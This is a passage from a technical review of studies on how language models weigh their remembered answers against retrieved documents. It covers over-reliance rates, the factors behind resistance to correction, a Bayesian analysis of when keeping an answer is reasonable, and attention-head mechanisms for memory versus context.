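| NewsQA | 0.8 | 27.1 | 0.5 | 28.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4 | 17.3 | 6.2 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 20.9 |
| SearchQA | 2.2 | 36.3 | 3.4 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 22.4 |
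| HotpotQA | 1.3 | 19.0 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 11.7 |
| Average | 1.6 | 21.3 | 2.2 | 20.6 | 3.5 | 15.9 |

The three models in the main study (Llama2-7B, Mixtral and Mistral-7B) kept their wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of conflicts, depending on the model and question set. Kortukov and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 separately, and it kept its wrong answers in 12.0% of conflicts on TriviaQA.

The counts suggest that more capable models don't keep more wrong answers overall, even though GPT-3.5's rate is higher. GPT-3.5 already answered most of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so it had only 766 conflicts, against 2,555 for Llama2-7B. It kept its wrong answer in 12.0% of them, or about 92 questions, while Llama2-7B did so in 3.4%, or about 87.

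### The same data under the OR formula

Retained answers and new errors together average about 23% for both Llama2-7B and Mixtral, and about 19% for GPT-3.5. So on the same data, a correct passage failed to fix the answer in about one case in fifty or nearly one in four, depending on how failure is defined.

The match with OR is not exact, because OR is calculated over all wrong closed-book answers, while Kortukov and colleagues dropped those that did not contradict the passage. The difference is small. For Llama2-7B on Natural Questions, the rate among conflicts is 20.4%. Including the 303 dropped questions would give 19.5% if the model had corrected all of its answers to them after seeing the passage, and 23.7% if it had corrected none.

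Grading errors have a larger effect. Kortukov and colleagues checked about 100 of Mixtral's incorrect updates on Natural Questions by hand. Of these answers, 42 had the wrong format, 10 were alternative correct answers, and 13 were correct where the dataset was wrong. Only 34 were clear failures to use the passage: Mixtral misread a table, picked the wrong item from the text, gave an answer that was not there, or wrongly said the answer was missing. In the remaining three, the passage was illegible or inadequate. If that sample is typical, Mixtral's OR on this set falls from 23% to about 9%. It would be nearer 18% if every answer in the wrong format was also wrong in substance.

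Stricter grading, by contrast, raises OR. Kortukov and colleagues repeated the Llama2-7B test with exact matching, which treats "three" and "3" as different answers, and kept the closed-book answers that posed no conflict. On Natural Questions, the share of correct updates fell from 79.6% to 39.3%, which would put OR at about 61%. Many of the answers marked wrong had been right from the start, so they didn't need to change.

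The user still gets a wrong answer whether the model repeats its original mistake or makes a new one. A repeated mistake is the clearer sign that memory interfered, since new ones often come from misreading the document. But the share of repeated mistakes probably understates memory's influence, because a false belief could also lead a model to a different wrong answer.

### When the passage mentions the old answer

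Kortukov and colleagues examined the cases where the model kept its wrong answer and found that the passage often contained that answer. One question asked for the main performer at that year's Super Bowl halftime show. Without the passage, the model answered Beyoncé. According to the passage, Coldplay headlined the show, and Beyoncé and Bruno Mars, who had headlined earlier ones, were guests. With the passage, the model still answered Beyoncé.

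Parametric bias means that a wrong remembered answer is harder to displace when it also appears in the document. When Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% across all passages. On Natural Questions, 615 passages contained the wrong answer and 6,303 did not, and the model kept its answer 8.8 percentage points more often in the first group. Since it kept its wrong answer 1.4% of the time overall, this implies a rate of about 9.4% when the passage contained that answer and about 0.6% when it did not.

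Some of that difference would arise even if memory had no influence. A model that misreads a passage usually picks another name from it, so its mistake can match the old answer only if the passage contains that answer. A model could easily pick Beyoncé by misreading the halftime passage. Kortukov and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they changed the text.

In the first, they masked the old answer by replacing its first token with a space. Retention fell in most cases, for example from 2.2% to 0.7% for Llama2-7B on SearchQA. But correct answers did not increase, and on the same set they fell from 61.5% to 60.9%. Masking mostly replaced repeated errors with new ones. Kortukov and colleagues suspect that limited reading ability caused some of the retained answers, since a model held back only by its old answer should have found the right one once the old one was masked.

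In the second experiment, the researchers added the old answer after the passage, preceded by the words "Unrelated text:". For example, one question asked which station besides BBC Radio 5 would carry a game. The passage listed the BBC stations that would broadcast it and was followed by "Unrelated text: talkSPORT". The addition raised retention of the old answer for every model on every question set, though a person would ignore it. On SQuAD, Llama2-7B's retention rose from 0.4% to 12.0%, and its correct answers fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. Mixtral's retention on SQuAD rose from 0.1% to 2.8%.

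The second result is strong evidence that a stray mention can make the model miss a question it would otherwise get right. It is weaker evidence that memory is the cause, because the model might repeat any name placed just before the question. Inserting a wrong answer the model had never given would settle this. If Llama also repeated that name 12% of the time, the cause would be copying from nearby text, while a much lower rate would point to memory.

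Adding the old answer raised the rate at which models kept it by an average of 7.9 points for Llama2-7B and 4.8 points for Llama2-70B, which is ten times larger. Further training on each question set reduced the 7B model's increase to 4.3 points. Including worked examples in the prompt did not reduce the increase.

Old answers are likely to appear in real documents because a page about a changing fact often includes its history. Kortukov and colleagues checked this with FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. Four models answered the questions without seeing any documents. Their answers appeared on the source page for 23% to 33% of the questions, and 44% to 62% of those answers were wrong. Multiplying the two figures for each model shows that the page contained the model's own wrong answer for 10% to 21% of the questions.

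### What perfect retrieval leaves out

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that it is "not a significant practical problem" when models ignore conflicting information in retrieved documents. Their data support this if ignoring a document means repeating the old answer. The claim is harder to defend if it covers every failure to correct a wrong answer, because even by the corrected estimate, Mixtral fails to correct roughly one in eleven of its wrong answers on Natural Questions.

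The conclusion also assumes perfect retrieval. Each prompt contained a single relevant passage with the right answer in it, and Kortukov and colleagues acknowledge that a real retriever can return noisy, outdated or irrelevant text. If an outdated page repeats the model's old answer, the correct passage has to outweigh both that page and the model's memory, which a test with a single true passage cannot measure. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* offers some evidence of this effect. When only some of the passages had been altered and others still carried the original answer, the model leaned towards the original.

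Kortukov and colleagues also used favourable prompts. For each question set, they tried 30 instructions on held-out questions and kept the one that produced the most correct answers when the model had the passage. For four of the six sets, that instruction told the model to extract the information directly from the context. The wording of the question mattered a lot in Fouilhé and colleagues' results, so a model given a vaguer instruction in a product could keep its wrong answers more often.

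### Rates for newer models

Similar tests exist for models newer than Llama2-7B and GPT-3.5. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, generated 1,000 questions from Wikipedia sentences and the web pages those sentences cite. They put the questions to eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, first closed-book and then with the top five documents from a retriever. They grouped the questions by whether the closed-book answer was correct and whether the retriever had found every document needed. The ranges below cover all eight models and exclude questions with a false premise.

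| Closed-book answer | Retrieval | Correct with the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete | 88.5–97.4% |
| Not correct | Complete | 82.3–88.2% |
| Correct | Incomplete | 68.2–90.0% |
| Not correct | Incomplete | 40.2–54.2% |

The second row is the closest to OR and implies a failure rate of 12% to 18%. That rate probably overstates over-reliance, because the prompt encouraged models to admit when they did not know an answer, and the group appears to include those admissions as well as false beliefs. Do and colleagues do not report how many of the failures repeated an earlier error.

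The first row is a baseline because memory and document agree there, so any error must have a cause other than false memory. GPT-5 failed on 3.1% of those questions and on 15.6% of those in the second row. False memories could explain part of the gap, but so could difficulty, since questions a model cannot answer from memory also tend to be harder to answer from documents. The gap is much smaller for Llama-4-Scout (11.5% against 17.7%), which suggests that most of its failures were ordinary reading errors.

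The labels in the last row may be unreliable, because models answered about half of those questions correctly even though both memory and retrieval were labeled as having failed. Do and colleagues suggest that other retrieved documents contained the answer or enough clues to work it out. They conclude that current models already read reliably and that better retrieval would bring larger gains than better generators.

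Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) report the most recent rates in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, dated 21 November. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions that require facts from several documents. When one of four open models gave a definite wrong answer closed-book, they asked it again with up to 3,000 words of extracts from the relevant documents. The extracts always included a passage with the right answer. They did not count admissions of ignorance as wrong closed-book answers, so this test fits the OR formula better than the previous one.

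The models corrected 1,641 of 1,843 wrong answers, so the overall OR was 11%. Pagadala and colleagues also ran versions in which the conversation already contained the model's old answer. The answer appeared as a hedged guess by the model, a confident statement by the model, or a claim by a user who insisted on it and asked for confirmation. The last three columns show the share of replies that repeated the old answer despite the extracts.

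| Model | Wrong closed-book | Still not correct | OR | Repeated: hedged | Repeated: confident | Repeated: user insists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 542 | 19 | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | 25 | 5.1% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 285 | 18 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 523 | 140 | 26.8% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 49.1% |

Nemotron accounts for more than two thirds of the uncorrected answers, so the overall rate of 11% doesn't describe any of the four models well. Some of the failures may be due to the extracts rather than the model, since the extracts always contained the answer but not necessarily every step needed to reach it.

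Pagadala and colleagues don't report a repeat rate for the version without a reminder. If parametric bias works as Kortukov and colleagues describe, it should be lower than the rate after a hedged guess, which was below 2% for three of the models. A smaller test used nine questions and passages chosen to settle them, and none of the 180 replies from five models included the old answer.

When the user insisted on the wrong answer, the accuracy of gpt-oss also fell, from 94.9% to 82.4%. The model declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user, so counting only repeated wrong answers understates the failures.

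Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B are the newest models here with a rate that fits the OR formula. Both are mid-sized open models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems. Among commercial models, GPT-5 is the newest with a comparable figure, the 15.6% above. *FutureBench* (2026) includes GPT-5.1 but reports accuracy over all questions, including those a model could already answer. *Question's Gambit* (2026) covers GPT-5.5 as a search agent and finds that 23 of the model's 79 wrong answers came after it had opened or cited a document with the evidence. This figure is a share of errors and doesn't measure how often the model started with a wrong answer.

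### Why the published rates differ

The next table shows these results alongside those from HealthContradict. Each row covers cases where the model's closed-book answer was wrong and the document supported the right one, except the third and fifth rows, which use looser criteria.

| Test | Models | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kortukov and colleagues, six question sets | Three open models | Old error repeated | 0.1–6.2% |
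| The same test | Llama2-7B, Mixtral | Any wrong answer | About 23% on average |
| The same test, exact matching, no filter | Llama2-7B on Natural Questions | Any answer in different words | About 61% |
| HealthContradict | Llama-3.1-8B, Meditron3-8B | Wrong choice of YES or NO | 66.5%, 38.3% |
| Do and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-5 | Any answer not correct | 12–18% |
| Pagadala and colleagues | Four open models | Any answer not correct | 3.5–26.8% |

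Differences in definition and grading explain the figures in the first three rows, but not why the HealthContradict figure is so much higher than the last two. Document length is unlikely to be the main reason, since the extracts from BrowseComp-Plus could be longer than an average HealthContradict page. The choice of model matters more, since GPT-4o had an OR of at most 11% on the same health pages, close to the overall figure for BrowseComp-Plus.

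The kind of answer probably contributes too. A passage that names Coldplay as the headliner contains the words the model has to produce, but a health page can support one answer without stating "yes" or "no", which makes it easier for a weak model to misread.

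## What makes a wrong answer hard to displace: confidence, familiarity and plausibility

Whether a model keeps an answer it learned in training when a document contradicts it depends partly on the model's prior confidence in that answer and how well known the subject is. It also depends on how believable the document's answer looks, how the document words the claim, and how often the claim appears. Most of the evidence comes from false documents, which researchers can easily produce and vary. This evidence shows what makes learned answers persist in general, but it applies less directly to cases where the model's answer is wrong and the document is correct.

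### Confidence and the size of the disagreement

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how six models respond to documents that are increasingly far from the truth. GPT-4o wrote the questions from drug reference pages, news articles and Wikipedia. The paper reports 1,294 questions, although its counts by domain add up to 1,278: 249 on drug dosages, 238 on news, 191 on sports records, and 200 each on dates, names and locations.

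The researchers then changed the answer in each source text by varying amounts. For dosages, news and sports records, they multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in steps of 20 years. For names and places, they made a slight, a significant and a comical version, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

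One question is about the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin for adults with an overactive bladder. Suppose the original page gives 30 mg and the altered pages give 3, 6, 12, 24, 36, 45, 60, 90, 150 and 300 mg. If a model answers 30 mg closed-book but 60 mg after reading the page with the doubled dose, it has replaced a right answer with a wrong one from the document. A model has kept a wrong answer despite correct evidence if it answers 20 mg closed-book and still does so after reading the original page.

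*ClashEval* has a measure for each failure. Prior bias has the same formula as the over-reliance rate (OR), and context bias has the same formula as the vulnerability rate (VM). However, the published values don't match the formulas. Wu and colleagues report a prior bias of 2.1% for GPT-4o, but applying the formula to their breakdown of its answers gives 9.7%. When only the document was right, GPT-4o repeated its wrong answer 4.1% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 5.6% of the time. The published values seem to leave out the different wrong answers and to divide by both kinds of conflict together, which halves the result. The next table shows the percentages calculated from the breakdown using the formulas.

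| Model | Kept its wrong answer | OR | Adopted the document's wrong answer | VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2 | 9.9 | 31.3 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1 | 11.9 | 40.1 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4 | 14.0 | 49.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 9.7 | 60.8 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 15.9 | 62.6 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3 | 4.1 | 20.7 | 52.9 | 79.2 |

All six models, which date from 2024 or earlier, were far more likely to be misled than to resist a correction. Wu and colleagues warn that they deliberately included many false documents, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

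For the three models whose token probabilities were available, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each closed-book answer. The higher this average, the less often the model followed the document. The fitted slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the average probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in how often the model followed the document.

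Models can assign high probability to wrong answers. On drug dosages, Llama-3's closed-book answers had an average probability of 0.79, but only 32% were correct. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.82 and 58%. GPT-4o also gained least from the correct page on dosages, where it reached 86% accuracy. By the same upper bound as for HealthContradict, its OR was at most 32% on dosages and 3% on news, where its average probability was only 0.47. But GPT-4o was slightly more confident about names than about dosages, and its OR on names was at most 2%. Confidence predicts resistance within a domain better than it explains differences between domains.

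Models also adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the expected one, and Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less often than GPT-4o for changes of the same size. This resistance protects a model that correctly remembers 30 mg from a page that gives 300 mg. But if the model wrongly remembers 3 mg, the correct figure is also ten times what it remembers and looks just as extreme. It is unclear whether the published curves cover that case, because the deviation is described in the text as the distance from the model's own answer, but in the caption as the distance from the reference answer.

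### Familiar subjects

*Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *UniKnow*, divides errors by whether the model could already answer the question. Kim, Choi and colleagues asked each question ten times without a document. They called the answer known if at least seven replies were correct and unknown if none were, and they dropped questions with one to six correct replies. When the passage contradicted a known answer, most of Llama-3 70B's errors came from memory. Memory accounted for the smallest share of errors when the passage supplied an unknown answer.

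That is mildly reassuring about over-reliance, because the second group covers the cases where a model lacks the right answer and is given a correct passage. However, the group combines ignorance with false belief. A model counts as not knowing whether it answers "malaria" ten times out of ten or names ten different diseases, but only in the first case is there a settled wrong answer for the passage to displace. The errors from memory in the first group are also unusual, because the remembered answer was true. Kim and colleagues created those conflicts by replacing the true answer in the passage with a false one.

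Models tend to hold more firmly to facts about well-known subjects. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this on five models with 450 short questions from PopQA about films, books, people and places. The study divided the questions into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which ranged from 27 to 492,490. Each question came with a one-sentence claim that contradicted the true answer, such as one naming the wrong director for a film.

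When the claim preceded the question, most models accepted it however famous its subject was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In another version, the conversation already contained the model's closed-book answer, and the user then presented the claim as a new source that disagreed. Acceptance fell to 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, and the subject's fame made a difference for all five models. Each roughly 2.7-fold rise in the subject's page views cut the odds of acceptance by 31% to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 84.6% of claims about the least-viewed subjects and 53.8% about the most-viewed. How often editors had revised the subject's Wikidata entry did not predict acceptance, though most PopQA facts are stable and the result might differ for facts that change.

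Fouilhé and colleagues found an effect of familiarity in only 17 of their 31 models. They used how common a country's name is in ordinary text to estimate how often it appeared in a model's training data. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may firmly store even rarely mentioned countries, or that word counts from ordinary text don't match those models' training data.

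Models make fewer mistakes about famous subjects, but those mistakes are probably harder to correct. A popular misconception would be the worst case, because the training text repeats the false claim itself, though none of these three studies tested misconceptions.

### Coherent text and the wording of a claim

Early tests found models stubborn partly because the test documents were badly made. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared passages edited by entity substitution with passages written from scratch. One edited sentence called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C., which the rest of the sentence supported.

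To create the new passages, the researchers had each of eight models answer a question and write a background passage for its answer. They kept only answers that the model repeated after reading its own passage. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer, and a separate program checked that the passage supported it. Models could choose the old answer, the new one or "uncertain". When given two passages for the new answer and none for the old, ChatGPT chose the old answer in 3.7% of its PopQA replies other than "uncertain", GPT-4 in 8.9% and PaLM2 in 15.8%.

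Some of these passages were true. For example, one model had named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. The published ratios combine such corrections with cases where the passage was false, so they show that models change their answers to match coherent text, but not whether they do so more readily when the text is true.

The wording of a single sentence also affects whether a model accepts a false claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each, about 66,000 statements in all. They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analysed 16, using only facts that each model knew. They counted a model as persuaded only if it affirmed the false claim in one question and rejected the true one in another.

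Across models, the more persuasive wordings included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority and the tone an adult uses with a small child. The less persuasive ones included questions, counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief and claims hedged with "might". Adding "definitely" made no significant difference. It is reasonable to give hedged claims less weight, but speaking as if to a child does not make a claim more likely to be true. If the same pattern holds for true claims, a page that hedges would correct a model's wrong answer less often than one that states the same fact bluntly. The benchmark cannot test this because all its claims are false.

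Fouilhé and colleagues found that question wording could change how often a model gave its remembered answer by 95 points, which suggests that the choice between a remembered answer and one in the prompt is not always a judgement about evidence. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in a plain question-and-answer format, but nearly always did when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, chose London about as often after reading that the capital is *not* London as after reading that it is. It seems to have repeated a recently mentioned name regardless of what the sentence meant. Larger Pythia models responded to the negation much more.

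### Order and repetition

Search systems usually return several documents, and some may support the model's old answer. Xie and colleagues gave models one passage supporting the remembered answer and one supporting a different answer, and varied the order. Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when it came last. PaLM2 also favoured the later passage, ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one, and GPT-4 hardly changed. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a small advantage for the first passage, which made Llama-3.1-70B 3.5% more likely to keep its answer. The direction of the effect depends on the model, so designers cannot rely on putting the best document first.

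The number of passages had a more consistent effect. ChatGPT kept its old answer 30% of the time when one passage supported it and two contradicted it, and 86% of the time when two supported it and one contradicted it. Following the majority would be reasonable if the passages were independent, but web pages often copy one another.

Naphade tested whether models distinguish copies from independent support, using GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents from web searches. On a random sample of 200 questions, four models received up to ten documents that opposed their closed-book answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. Paraphrases reversed more answers (70% to 76%, compared with 63% to 68% for different documents), but successful reversals took more attempts (1.7 to 2.2 on average, compared with 1.3 to 1.5).

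A language model wrote the paraphrases, so some of their advantage may come from smoother text. Rewriting the different documents as well would have made the comparison fairer. The preference for paraphrases also weakened in Llama-3.1-70B when the prompt already contained one document on each side. Fouilhé and colleagues found that plain repetition had an even stronger effect in the Pythia models. Stating a false capital twice instead of once made every model choose it 85% to 97% of the time.

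Adding related documents can also make a model less likely to use a correct one. Wu and colleagues added four to each prompt. When Claude Opus had answered wrongly without any documents and the original document was right, it gave the correct answer 78% of the time, down from 90% with the original document alone. Most of the drop came from new wrong answers, as the share of cases where the model kept its first wrong answer rose only from 4.2% to 6.7%.

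Larger models shifted their probabilities less in Naphade's tests. A curve fitted to ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters implies that a 70-billion-parameter model shifts about a third less than a one-billion-parameter model, though size explained less than half of the variation. The paper also describes Llama-3.1-70B as ten times steadier than an 8-billion-parameter model. That comparison is doubtful because the two figures behind it nearly match the changes in each model's average probability of "yes", and upward and downward shifts cancel out in that average.

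### An answer the model can see

The same model can hold to an answer too strongly in one setting and abandon it too easily in another, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then passed on advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They either left the first model's answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

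Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice opposed the answer, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Seeing its answer also raised the model's confidence when there was no advice. Simply copying the visible answer does not explain these effects. In a separate test with an easy question about even numbers, the researchers displayed a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. It changed its real answers only 8.8% of the time.

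In the same experiment, Gemma deferred too much to opposing advice when its first answer was hidden. It lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as an ideal reasoner would have, while supporting advice raised its confidence by nearly the right amount. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice provides no information, so its advice should never change an answer. Yet Gemma usually switched to that adviser's answer if its own confidence was below 0.77. With an adviser that was right 70% of the time, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 0.96, when the threshold should have been 0.70.

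A standard RAG prompt resembles the hidden condition, because it contains a document but no earlier answer. A long chat in which the model has already answered resembles the visible one. This difference could explain much of the apparent contradiction between studies that find models resist correction and studies that find they accept what they are told too easily. It fits the drop from 99.1% to 85.1% that Jeripity Venkata found for Claude, although the second prompt in that study also mentioned a disagreement, which may have made the model more cautious. One important difference between documents and the advice is that documents give reasons, whereas Kumaran and colleagues supplied only a letter and an accuracy figure.

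### When resistance is reasonable

Keeping an answer against a document is sometimes the right decision, and Bayes' rule gives the conditions. Suppose the two answers differ and exactly one is right. Let m be the probability, before reading, that the remembered answer is right, and r the probability that a document of this kind is right. If memory and document err independently, then

P(memory is right) = m(1 − r) ÷ [m(1 − r) + (1 − m)r]

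This exceeds one half whenever m is greater than r, so a reasoner should keep its answer only if it is more reliable than the document.

Suppose 90% of the documents in a collection are right, and a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to its answers about both capital cities and drug doses. By the formula, when a document disagrees with the model's remembered answer, that answer has a 92% chance of being right, so the model keeps it in both subjects. Now suppose the stated confidence is accurate for capitals, but only 60% of the dose answers are right. The table counts the conflicts in 1,000 questions on each subject and leaves out the few cases in which both sources are wrong.

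| | Capitals | Doses |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right, document wrong | 99 | 60 |
| Memory wrong, document right | 9 | 360 |
| Correct if the model keeps its answer | 99 of 108 | 60 of 420 |
| Correct if it follows the document | 9 of 108 | 360 of 420 |

The model behaves identically in both columns. Its resistance produces a net gain of 90 correct answers for capitals and a net loss of 300 for doses. Its OR is 100% in both because it keeps every wrong answer that a correct document could have fixed. A high OR alone therefore doesn't show that a model is resisting unreasonably; we also need to know how often the model is right at that level of confidence. The gap assumed between confidence and accuracy for doses is plausible, since Llama-3's dosage answers in *ClashEval* had an average probability of 0.79 and an accuracy of 32%, although an average over tokens is only a rough measure of belief.

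By the same rule, one opposing document lowers the 0.99 answer's chance of being right to 92%, two independent ones lower it to 55%, and three lower it to 12%. Three paraphrases of one document should lower it only to 92%, so the preference for paraphrases in GroupQA is an error.

Under this rule, what Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias can be reasonable. When they gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its old answer and one against it, it kept the old answer 65% of the time. Two equally reliable passages cancel out, so if GPT-4 had reason to think its old answer more likely than the alternative, it should have kept it every time. The parametric bias found with real documents is different, because the old answer often appears in those documents without any support.

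The reliability of the documents, r, depends on the collection, not the question, and so does the harm from always following the text. Pham and Tran (2026) show in *Don't Pick a Winner* that every fixed policy for choosing between memory and text has this weakness. They score each method by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the text scored between 64 and 72 when the documents were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong.

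Pham and Tran also tested whether the strength of the disagreement between a model and a document shows which to trust. They measured how far a document shifted Llama-3.1-8B's next-word probabilities. Among questions with a wrong document, the average shift was 0.375 when the model's closed-book answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so there was no meaningful difference. If a model's closed-book answer is 3 mg and the document gives 30 mg, theסize of the shift alone doesn't show which dose is correct.

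## Inside the network: how the remembered and the read answer compete

Confidence, wording and repetition help predict whether a model keeps a remembered answer, but they don't explain how the network produces it. When a model's weights are public, researchers can trace the remembered answer and the one in the supplied text through its layers, and alter single components to see whether the output changes. Most of these experiments use small models and false statements about well-known facts.

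### How a transformer arrives at a word

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token in the prompt. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these experiments use, has 768 numbers per token and 12 layers. Each list starts out representing the token alone, and every layer then adds to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. At each position, a head compares the current state with the states up to that point and gives each one a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is

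w₁V(x₁) + w₂V(x₂) + … + wₙV(xₙ)

Here x is the state at each position, w is its weight, and V is a transformation learned in training. If the prompt contains the passage about Tesla's cholera followed by the question, a head that puts nearly all its weight on "cholera" can carry that word to the last position, where the model forms its answer. V can also change what the head carries. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one head that took a country's name and partly converted it into the capital, and another that mostly amplified whichever answer was already ahead.

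When a model processes the word "Tesla", its feed-forward layers might add stored associations with electricity, Smiljan or malaria. Attention heads in later layers can then carry these to the end of the prompt, so recalling a fact usually involves both feed-forward and attention layers.

After the last layer, the model compares the state at the final position with a learned pattern for each token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. Each comparison gives a logit, the token's raw score. Only the difference between two logits matters for the choice between two tokens:

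P(a) ÷ P(b) = e^(logit of a − logit of b)

A lead of 2 makes one token about 7.4 times as likely as the other.

The final state is a sum, so each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step just before the comparison. Researchers can therefore work out how much each head or feed-forward layer added to an answer's score. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that recall combines contributions from heads that attend to the subject, heads that attend to the relation in the question, and heads that attend to both. Some heads also contribute attributes irrelevant to the question, which could be one reason a model answers "malaria" when the question is about 1873.

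### Observing and intervening

The logit lens takes the hidden state after an intermediate layer, such as layer 6, and applies the model's final step to it, which scores each token in the vocabulary. The scores show which answer is ahead at that layer. They can mislead, especially in early layers, where the state may hold information in a form that the final step cannot decode. They also don't show whether later layers use that answer.

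Activation patching tests whether a component affects the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, saves the component's output from one run and inserts it into the other. If the final answer changes, the inserted output caused the change. Simpler interventions set the output to zero, which removes the component, or multiply it by a chosen number.

Patching needs a suitable second prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that one is hard to find when a model has learned conflicting facts about the same person. A prompt about someone absent from training may not trigger recall at all, and a prompt about a similar person may mix up the two memories. The paper instead copies activations from a separate model that learned only the clean version.

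### One conflict, layer by layer

The table below tracks the logits for "malaria" and "cholera" at the last position through a 12-layer model that has the Tesla passage in its prompt. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| After layer | What the preceding layers added | Malaria | Cholera | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Little about either disease | 0.8 | 0.5 | Malaria by 0.3 |
| 6 | Stored links between the young Tesla and illness | 5.0 | 2.5 | Malaria by 2.5 |
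| 8 | The word "cholera" from the passage | 7.5 | 9.0 | Cholera by 1.5 |
| 10 | More copying from the passage | 10.5 | 13.0 | Cholera by 2.5 |
| 12 | Smaller additions to both | 13.0 | 15.0 | Cholera by 2.0 |

The two logits cross between layers 6 and 8. Both keep rising, because anything that marks the answer as a disease raises both. The logit for "cholera" finishes 2 higher, which gives it 88% of the two words' combined probability.

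Now suppose that a head in layer 11 subtracts 3 from the logit of "cholera". The final logits are then 13.0 for "malaria" and 12.0 for "cholera", so "malaria" gets 73% of the probability the two words share. The logit lens would show "cholera", the passage's answer, ahead through layer 10 and behind from layer 11. A model in which no head copied "cholera" to the last position would also answer "malaria", but its logit for "cholera" would stay low in every layer.

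Patching could confirm the cause of the late reversal. The researcher would run the model on the passage with the disease blanked out, save the output of the layer-11 head and insert it into the original run. Without the word "cholera" in the passage, the head would have nothing to suppress. If the model then answered "cholera", the head's response to that word caused the original error.

The scale of the example comes from GPT-2 small, in which Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*Competition of Mechanisms*, 2024) found that the average logits of the remembered answer and the answer in the text both rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 in the last. The gap between them started to widen after the fifth layer. In the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues examined with the logit lens, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

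### Heads that favour memory or the text

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) showed in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* that changing a single attention head can reverse most answers. They paired 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the country's capital. In Pythia-1.4B, they measured how much each of the 384 heads added to the logits of "Warsaw" and "London". Memory heads favour the remembered answer, and context heads favour the answer in the text.

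Yu and colleagues then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7. Answers from the text rose from 26% to 86.2%, and remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%. Nothing else in the model or the prompt changed, so the intervention caused the shift. But the negative multiplier made the head push against "Warsaw" about 70% as hard as it had pushed for it, which is a stronger intervention than silencing the head. Reversing the head can therefore control the answer, but this doesn't prove that the head's ordinary contribution decides it.

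Amplifying the same head had much less effect, raising remembered answers only to about 50%. Yu and colleagues found that the head's weights mainly promoted geographical words. When they applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a set of facts on many subjects, remembered answers and answers from the text both became less common, and invalid answers increased. The head probably handles knowledge of places rather than controlling a general preference for memory.

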